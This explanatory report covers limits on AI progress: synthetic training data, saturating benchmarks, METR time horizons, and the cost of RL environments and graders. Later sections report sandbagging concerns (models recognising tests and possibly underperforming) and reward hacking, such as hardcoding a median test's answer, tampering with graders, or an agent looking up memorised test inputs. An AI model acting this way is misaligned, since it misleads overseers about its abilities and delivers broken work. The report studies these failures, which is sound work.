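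Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text became less useful for training as models grew. They project that large models trained only on rephrased text will perform worse than those trained on web text, and that the benefit of adding some synthetic textbooks will shrink.

Three other sets of experiments found no such decline. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports gains of 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 percentage points over a lightly filtered web dataset for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The gains over NVIDIA's synthetic data, a tougher comparison, were 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Niklaus and colleagues found gains of 4.7 to 5.2 points at four model sizes from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found larger gains when they made the student model five times bigger.

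The study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to simulating a real shortage of human text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens of human text, tuning the number of passes as in the group's earlier work on repetition, and reached a loss of 3.55 on held-out web text. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Training on a mix of the rewrites and the originals lowered the loss to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to add much.

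Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadocument" raised the multiplier to 1.64. Inserting machine-written explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. These gains added to those from averaging several models.

Kim and colleagues added synthetic text to a fixed amount of human text. In their model-size tests, Kang and colleagues instead replaced some fresh web text with synthetic text, keeping the total at 50 billion tokens. Larger models make better use of fresh text, which could explain why replacing some of it does more harm as models grow.

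The figure of 1.48 may partly reflect knowledge passed to the student from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues answer that a stronger student should then have gained less, but it gained more. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. That experiment is good evidence that self-improvement is possible, but it doesn't measure how much a frontier model would gain.

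None of these students had more than 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's total.

### What developers report

Large developers already use synthetic text in pretraining, despite the theoretical worries. The figures below come from Tramel, except the GLM-4.5 figure, which comes from the AI company Hugging Face.

| Model or dataset | Developer | Reported synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
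| Phi-4 | Microsoft | About 400 billion tokens, 40% of the training mix |
| Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA | 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens |
| Nemotron code data, version 2 | NVIDIA | 340 billion tokens |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 500 billion tokens of reasoning, for a stage after the main pretraining |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | "Trillions" of tokens |

Most of this growth has come from rephrasing. Tramel notes that Microsoft's later Phi models went back to including web text, because nobody can list everything a model ought to know. In Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, training once on ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on a single one.

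Text with worked reasoning seems to have effects that last into later training. In a study Tramel describes, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, one-fifth of them reasoning data. It scored 49.9% on code after pretraining, compared with 40.9% without the reasoning data. After reinforcement learning, the scores on a harder coding test were 32.4% with the reasoning data and 13.2% without it.

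Much less is public about the strongest models. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 and xAI's Grok among the models whose developers have reported using or benefiting from rephrased text, but gives no proportions. Dubois thinks the field hasn't quite reached the data wall and that synthetic data can work well when text is scarce, but he declined to describe OpenAI's practice. Outsiders don't know what share of the leading models' pretraining text is synthetic, which models wrote it, or how much human text it started from, so they can't tell how much of the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, if any, is due to synthetic text.

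### The cost in compute and checking

Tramel gives the total compute for training on synthetic text as:

C = 6·N_train·D_train + 2·N_gen·D_gen

N_train is the number of parameters in the trained model, and D_train is the number of tokens it trains on. N_gen is the number of parameters in the generator, and D_gen is the number of tokens it writes. A 12-billion-parameter generator uses about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP to write 1.9 trillion tokens, which is 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens.

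Rephrasing text with a smaller model is cheap. Niklaus and colleagues made a 486-billion-token dataset in about 14,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 450,000 GPU-hours, or a little over $1 million at the rental prices Tramel quotes. A 70-billion-parameter model took about 352,000 GPU-hours to write an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens.

Training on the extra text takes far more compute than writing it. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, training on a token takes about 90 times as much compute as writing it with the generator Niklaus and colleagues used. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the best settings for simple rephrasing imply a training run of about 12.8 billion tokens, counting repeats, for an improvement equal to that from 96 million more tokens of human text. The settings for megadocuments imply about 64 billion tokens, for an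 improvement equal to that from 130 to 160 million more tokens of human text.

If the same multipliers held for frontier models and training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, training would use up human text only six to nine months later. Rephrasing could help more by making poor pages usable. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rewritten low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. If rewriting could make all 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web usable, the stock of distinct text would be three to eight times the current estimate, which would delay the date it runs out by roughly one and a half to three years. That is an upper limit, because rewriting high-quality pages still produced a higher score, 14.30.

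Filtered solutions can take much more compute to produce, because the model also has to generate the attempts that fail. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters must produce 10 trillion tokens of correct solutions. If one attempt in ten passes, generating all the attempts takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2% of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training. If one in a hundred passes, the share rises to about 20%.

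Computers can easily check code by running it, and mathematics problems by comparing the results with known answers. Most other writing can't be checked this way. Niklaus and colleagues found that mathematics problems in the right format could still contain wrong arithmetic, and mistakes in a history essay or a medical explanation are harder to catch. A developer who wants new writing of that kind, rather than rewordings of existing human text, has to pay experts to check it or rely on another model, whose errors can pass into the training data.

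## Can tests still show whether a new model is better?

Developers choose between training methods largely by comparing test scores. To decide between two mixtures of training text, for example, a team can train a small model on each, test both, and train the full-sized model on the mixture that scored better. A wrong choice carries over into the final model.

Wang argues in *Your Evals Will Break and You Won't See It Coming* that evaluation is the bottleneck for the next jump in capability, rather than data, architecture or training. Most benchmarks and safety tests are built on the assumption that the next model will be a stronger version of the current one. If it is a different kind of system, Wang expects the tests to stop working without any visible sign.

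Even without such a jump, tests become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. Suppose one training method is better than another by enough to raise a score from 50% to 51%. For models that already score about 97%, the same improvement adds only about 0.1 points, because there are few questions left to improve on. The table gives the probability that the better method gets the higher score, assuming that all questions are equally hard and that chance affects each answer independently.

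| Typical score | 500 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 92% |
| 97% | 54% | 69% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. Real comparisons usually do somewhat better than the figures in the table, because giving both models the same questions removes some of the noise.

### How many benchmarks have saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores can't reliably separate the top models and the best score is close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the top models are bunched together but the best score is not close to that limit, the paper calls the benchmark "stagnated", since a later advance may spread the scores out again.

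They went through 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. After dropping those with little use or poor records, and adding some to fill gaps, they had 60, all text-only. For each one they calculated an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when that difference is small compared with SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Saturation was common even among newer benchmarks. It affected 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

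The count of 29 depends heavily on how the study treats noise. It replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as having about 32. If the top five models on such a test score between 85% and 90%, the index is about 0.7. If all 1,000 questions were counted, the index would be almost zero, and the best model would be clearly ahead of the fifth. The index also uses the best score so far as the test's ceiling, so five models that all score 40% can produce a high value, as the study acknowledges. The result is therefore better read as showing that the leading models score close together on about half of the common tests.

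Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age. Tests with more questions were also less saturated, though this is partly built into the saturation index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only eight of the 60 tests were private. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones.

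FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is the best-known hard mathematics benchmark. Experts wrote it, but its hardest set of problems, Tier 4, still went from almost too hard to almost too easy for the best models in 14 months. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 measured a great deal of progress in that time, and its saturation is a sign that models got much better at mathematics.

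### Why an even pace can look like a slowdown

The limited range of difficulty in any fixed set of questions, which *The Benchmark Ceiling* blames for saturation, also distorts charts of scores. A standard formula from test theory shows how:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

In this formula, p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The table shows a series of models on a test whose questions are all equally hard. Ability rises by the same amount from each model to the next.

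| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

Someone who saw only the scores might report a breakthrough in the middle and a halt in progress at the end. The last models' abilities are also hard to estimate. With 200 questions, the uncertainty in estimated ability is nearly four times as large at a score of 98.2% as at 50%.

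Converting scores to ability with this formula removes the apparent slowdown, but only if the formula is right. A benchmark mainly ranks models, and many scales of ability would preserve the same ranking. The same models could show steady progress on one scale and slowing progress on another. Unlike weight or temperature, a score has no natural unit, so we can't tell from a chart of scores alone whether progress is slowing.

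### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR tries to measure models' abilities in a meaningful unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't describe how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

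METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the length of the task, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Results can vary a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

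By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks that long, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

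METR published a larger update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Cotra puts growth from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, or less than fourfold.

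### How far to trust the time horizons

The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model because a line through several years of models averages out much of the error. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would take about 13 months to grow that much. Comparing two neighbouring models therefore gives little information about the pace of progress.

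ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error hardly affects the doubling time if it is the same at every task length, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing the slope.

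ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out errors that grow with task length using the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the chart would understate the growth. Another concern is that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates, according to Faisal. This matters most for the longest tasks, and so for the newest models.

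Human time is also an imperfect unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on METR's chart may have required little improvement in the models. If a model series kept the same doubling time after passing 30 minutes, it would have been improving faster than before.

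Timing people on tasks also gets more expensive as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at, say, $100 an hour, timing them costs $12,000, and a suite of 100 such tasks costs $1.2 million. People who fail a task still have to be paid, but they provide no completion time. At the current doubling rate, a horizon of one working week in November 2026 would become a working year by about mid-2028. To measure a year-long task properly by then, METR would have to start its human testers a year earlier, and the horizon would grow tenfold while they worked.

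### Weaker results on judgment and real work

METR's tasks have mostly had clear goals and answers that a computer can check, but the November update added some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded them considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to stay hard to establish because there are so few judgment tasks.

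METR had found similar weaknesses in Mythos 5 in June. The model generally beat an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the hardest software tasks, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

Companies' internal records suggest a large gap between test results and everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff gave to models. Faisal gives the resulting 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimates that METR's chart implies horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the same models, or roughly nine and six hours.

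These ratios probably overstate the difference in ability. Naam didn't have METR measurements for the models, so he inferred them from Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, which adds another uncertain conversion. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, for example because a necessary file was missing, even a perfect model would succeed only 80% of the time, and any mistake would push it below the threshold. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the analysis. Workplace tasks also depend on knowledge of the project, which METR deliberately excludes from its own tasks.

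But METR has seen part of the same gap in its own research, where models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this the "evaluation gap". It makes models look better than they are, so it can't explain an apparent slowdown on benchmarks, but a rising score may exaggerate how much models have improved at real work.

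### Leaked questions and models that recognise tests

Contamination can also inflate scores. It happens when test questions or their answers get into the training data, so a model can recall an answer without working it out. Akhtar and colleagues cite an experiment in which training directly on a test produced nearly perfect accuracy. Contamination can later make progress appear to slow, because scores fall when a developer replaces a leaked test with a fresh one, even though the model is no worse.

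Models can also exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses both software and people to look for runs where this happened, and reviewers change the scores where necessary. This is partly why an evaluation that should take about a day of computing usually takes one or two weeks.

Some models can tell that they are taking a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test could behave more carefully than usual, which is mainly a problem for safety tests, or perform worse on purpose, which could hide an improvement in capability. The study measured only recognition, not how often models do either.

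### What could replace saturated tests

The most direct remedy is to write harder tests. This has worked repeatedly, but each new test costs more to build and may not stay useful for long. Unsolved mathematics problems have no known answers that could leak, and a computer can check a formal proof. But nobody can be sure how hard a problem is until someone solves it, and once the solution is published, a later model may have been trained on it. These problems also cover only a small part of what people want from AI.

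Another approach, used by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combines many tests into one scale. They explain that a single test can compare only models that score in the middle of its range, and models pass through that range too quickly for one test to show a long trend. Their method gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. Models that took both an older and a newer test link the two on the common scale. A saturated test stops adding information about new models but still helps to place old ones.

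The combined index extends the range, but it still depends on an assumed formula for turning scores into ability, which affects claims about acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on such an index. Its estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that progress was about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That figure has a definite meaning only if equal steps on the index represent equal improvements. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

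Field trials directly measure how useful a model is in real work, and people who grade the whole result can catch faults that a program misses. But trials are slow. Over a six-month trial, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would more than triple, so the results would describe a model that people had already replaced. Developers can also compare base models by loss, which has not yet hit a ceiling in practice, but loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds later.

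### Losing sight of progress without stopping it

So far, models have kept improving after outgrowing the tests built for them. METR's hardest tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, but the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. The time horizon also kept growing through the months when METR considered its highest measurements unreliable. Even with public tests saturated, developers have had enough guidance to keep making progress.

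Outside evaluators have lost more of their ability to tell whether a new model is better than developers have. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests were a small supplement, so Anthropic had far more evidence about the model than METR did.

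Uncertain test results have also affected how companies release models. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models in 2025 with extra protections against misuse, because they could neither prove nor rule out that the models would help someone make dangerous weapons.

If weak tests slow capability, the effect should be strongest where checking is difficult. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress on other skills may not have sped up as much. Those skills may be improving more slowly, or they may be improving just as fast without a measure good enough to show it. METR's evaluation-design task gives some support to the first explanation, because its researchers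 looked closely at the models' work and found it weak. Opus 5.5's improvement on evaluation design suggests that progress has continued even there.

Developers can pay people to grade such work, but comparing training methods takes many grades. If each of two methods produces 500 answers and an expert takes half an hour to grade each answer, a single comparison takes 500 hours, or $50,000 at $100 an hour. Even then, if the better method's true advantage is one point, as in the first example, the developer would choose the worse one more than a third of the time.

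## Does training depend on grading that is hard to supply?

Comparing two training methods may take about a thousand expert grades. Reinforcement learning takes far more, because every attempt needs a score. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. If the model tried each task 64 times, one pass would need about 1.6 million grades. If each grade took an expert half an hour and cost $50, the total would be $79 million. A computer can grade the code by running tests for a tiny fraction of that cost.

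In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers. RLVR needs no new human text, but someone has to supply the tasks and the checks.

### One coding task, step by step

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. They describe a task as a prompt plus a grader. The environment is the setting the model works in, such as a copy of a code repository with tools to edit and run the code.

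Suppose a repository has a function that finds the median of a list, and it goes wrong when the list has an even number of entries. The prompt asks for a fix. The grader runs two tests. One checks that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2, which already works and must keep working. The other checks that the median of 4, 1, 3 and 2 is 2.5, which fails until the model repairs the function. Training then goes like this:

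1. The model makes eight separate attempts. In each one it reads the code, writes a change and perhaps runs it.
2. The grader gives 1 to an attempt that passes both tests and 0 to any other. Say two of the eight pass.
3. The training software subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each score. The successes now have +0.75 and the failures −0.25. (GRPO, a common method, also rescales these numbers.)
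4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is 6%. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, tasks therefore become less useful for training, and the developer needs harder ones.

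### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the answer's quality, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with thorough tests have the first four. Averaging many pass-or-fail results makes ranking possible too.

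Much of the ease of grading comes from work people did in advance. Someone wrote the answer key for a competition problem and the tests for the median function.

Research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, lacks most of these properties. Experts disagree about it, and the results of a choice may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. Wei illustrates slow checking with a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test.

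If a model takes thousands of actions on a long project and gets one score at the end, the score gives little information about which actions helped. Developers can score the steps along the way, but then someone has to decide what a good step looks like. Slow attempts also leave chips idle because the rest of the batch has to wait for them, although Kourabi and Patel describe ways to keep training in the meantime.

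Physical experiments cost money every time they are run. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes several hours. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000.

### Does progress follow ease of checking?

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei expected AI to solve problems with all five of the properties he links to easy verification within a few years.

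The results of 2026 mostly fit the view that training depends on grading that is hard to supply. Models have now largely solved FrontierMath's hardest problems, whose answers a program can check. They did worse on METR's judgment tasks, and *EuroExec* (2026) found that frontier models fell short of experts on the kind of business decisions European executives face.

But models have also improved at work that no program can grade. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark includes tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or a set of slides, and experts compare each result with a professional's. Kourabi and Patel report that by January 2026 experts judged GPT-5.2's work to be at least as good as the professional's 71% of the time.

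The historical record is also weaker evidence for the law than it looks. Wei points out that almost all popular benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. Since benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, we can't infer from this record how AI would have done on them. Developers have also put more effort into code and mathematics than into most other skills, so AI's lead in those areas may partly reflect that effort. Whenever an easily checked problem stays unsolved, a defender of the law can say that the problem may be unsolvable.

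*The Second Half*, an essay by Shunyu Yao, is more optimistic about RL itself. Yao argues that one recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, competition mathematics and much else, so evaluation becomes more important than training. On this view, the scarce skill is choosing problems and tests worth optimising for. Yao is now chief scientist at Tencent and also in charge of its AI data department, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of China's training-data market.

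### What tasks cost and who sells them

Developers can produce many coding tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, and no working test broke. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, just under 5%. In a related method, a model plants bugs in working code. *FrogNano* (2026) generates new tasks while a small coding model trains.

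Other fields need people. Lawyers, doctors and accountants design tasks and write solutions or scoring guides, while engineers build copies of the software those professionals use. In China, 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions. These are some of the reported prices:

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One RL task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
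| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Full record of a workplace task, China | Up to about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | 硅星人Pro |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, two founders told Barber and Denain.

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at the usual prices. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so using them all would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. Task prices alone are therefore unlikely to stop a large developer, though a cheap, badly built task could waste more in compute than it cost to buy.

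The suppliers have grown quickly, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves or from leaks. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Scale AI, a data vendor, says nearly half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments. Mercor, which hires experts for AI developers, raised money at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026, twice its value 13 months earlier. Mercor's chief executive claims that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

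That figure multiplies one month's revenue by twelve. It is also gross revenue, as *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) notes, and about two-thirds goes to the contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) cites a leaked financial document showing $614 million of revenue in the first half of the year, 91% of it from developers of foundation models. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate of $500 million a year for the six largest, covering data services of all kinds.

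### Quality is harder to buy

Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble managing experts and checking their work than finding them. One worry was that contractors would have a language model do the job.

Z Finance describes an extreme case from China. A developer ordered 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan each. After subcontractors took their shares, the students who did the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Buyers usually inspect only 3% to 5% of an order, so suppliers prepared the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. These details come from industry insiders, and it is unclear how typical they are. Chinese buyers have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help.

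Even well-known tasks can have bad graders. 硅星人Pro reports that a spot check of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, found serious problems in 59.4% of them, and that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. A grader used in training penalizes correct solutions if it is too narrow and rewards wrong ones if it is too loose.

### Rubrics, model graders and proof checkers

A rubric breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones. For a legal memo, it might give points for naming the right statute, noticing a missed deadline and advising the client to settle. A model then scores each answer against the rubric. People write most rubrics, though Kourabi and Patel mention companies that have models draft them. A rubric gives points only for what its author thought of, so an excellent but unexpected answer can score badly.

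Model graders can also work without a rubric. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of grader, those that only read the answer and the material supplied with it, and those that check the answer through explicit steps. Developers already use model verdicts as RL rewards and as filters for training data.

These graders have consistent biases. Many prefer longer answers, answers with lists, and their own writing. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that even strong graders, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several. That model is now old, but *EuroExec* reproduced known grader biases on the first attempt with a frontier model in August 2026.

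Learned reward models make grading cheaper. A developer collects human preferences between pairs of answers once, trains a model to predict them, and uses its predictions to score as many new answers as needed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works this way. The scores reflect the tastes of the people who supplied the preferences, and they may be wrong for answers unlike any those people saw.

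Formal proof checkers are much harder to fool. The model writes code and a mathematical proof that the code meets a precise specification, and a program checks every step of the proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used such a checker as the reward. On one benchmark outside the training tasks, the trained model's success rate at writing verified code rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. But a proof only shows that the code meets the specification. Someone still has to write the right specification, and nobody can write a precise one for a good business strategy.

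### Why a weak judge saves few expert labels

A developer might let a model grade thousands of answers, have experts grade a few hundred of the same ones, and use the overlap to correct the model's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. The corrected estimate of a model's true score is:

estimate = average judge score on N answers + average of (expert score − judge score) on n answers

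When N is very large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the n answers that experts graded. The judge reduces this uncertainty only to the extent that its scores correlate with the experts' scores. If that correlation is ρ, the best unbiased method still needs at least (1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels as using experts alone.

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the tested model gets answers right. Such a judge saves at most half of the labels. Suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and the judge misgrades 10 of the 100. The saving depends on which errors the judge makes:

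| Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | ρ² | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.44 | 44% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | None |

Suppose experts rate ten of 100 answers as bad, and an automated judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge catches all ten bad answers but also rejects ten good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. A judge that approved everything would also agree with the experts 90% of the time while catching no bad answers, so a high agreement rate means little when most answers are good.

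Without correction, a judge can even reverse a ranking of models. This happens on yes-or-no questions if every model gets right all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so more accurate models get lower scores.

In experiments on MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, the possible saving was usually less than half, and often much less. Most of the exceptions involved a strong judge grading a much weaker model. With a saving of at most half, the earlier $50,000 comparison of two training methods would still cost at least $25,000.

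The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues' more general bound allows a saving of up to 95% in expert grading. The proof also assumes that the developer picks answers for expert grading at random, though choosing them more carefully helped only a little in their tests.

The bound applies to measuring a model's average score. RL uses grades to train the model, and a judge that is no better than the model can still be useful for that. Random grading errors partly cancel over many attempts, but a consistent bias pushes the model in the same direction at every step.

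### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. In the median example, the model could add a line that returns 2.5 whenever the list is 4, 1, 3, 2. Both tests would then pass, and training would make such tricks more likely. *FrogNano* uses a broader definition that also includes obtaining hidden tests or solutions and tampering with the grader. Barber and Denain mention models that found the fix in later versions of the same repository.

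*SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents for reward hacking on long projects. Each project had a written specification, visible tests that tried one feature at a time, and held-out tests that combined the same features as a real user would. It measured hacking as the drop in pass rate from the visible to the held-out tests. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones, and the drop was larger for smaller models. In one extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised test inputs.

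The gap probably overstates deliberate cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't prove reward hacking, and it counts only cases that a reviewing model confirms, such as copied test values. A weak model can, without cheating, write features that work separately but fail together, which would also explain why smaller models did worse. The distinction matters less for training, because the visible tests reward broken software either way.

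Developers can make reward hacking harder by hiding some tests, blocking access to later versions of the code and limiting what the model may change. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of frontier coding models, hardened every layer of its test system that the researchers controlled. Barber and Denain report that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but that it was still a top concern. They also report that making a grader robust takes many rounds of fixes. Reward hacking therefore raises the cost of each usable task, but it hasn't stopped RL from working on code.

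### Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over?

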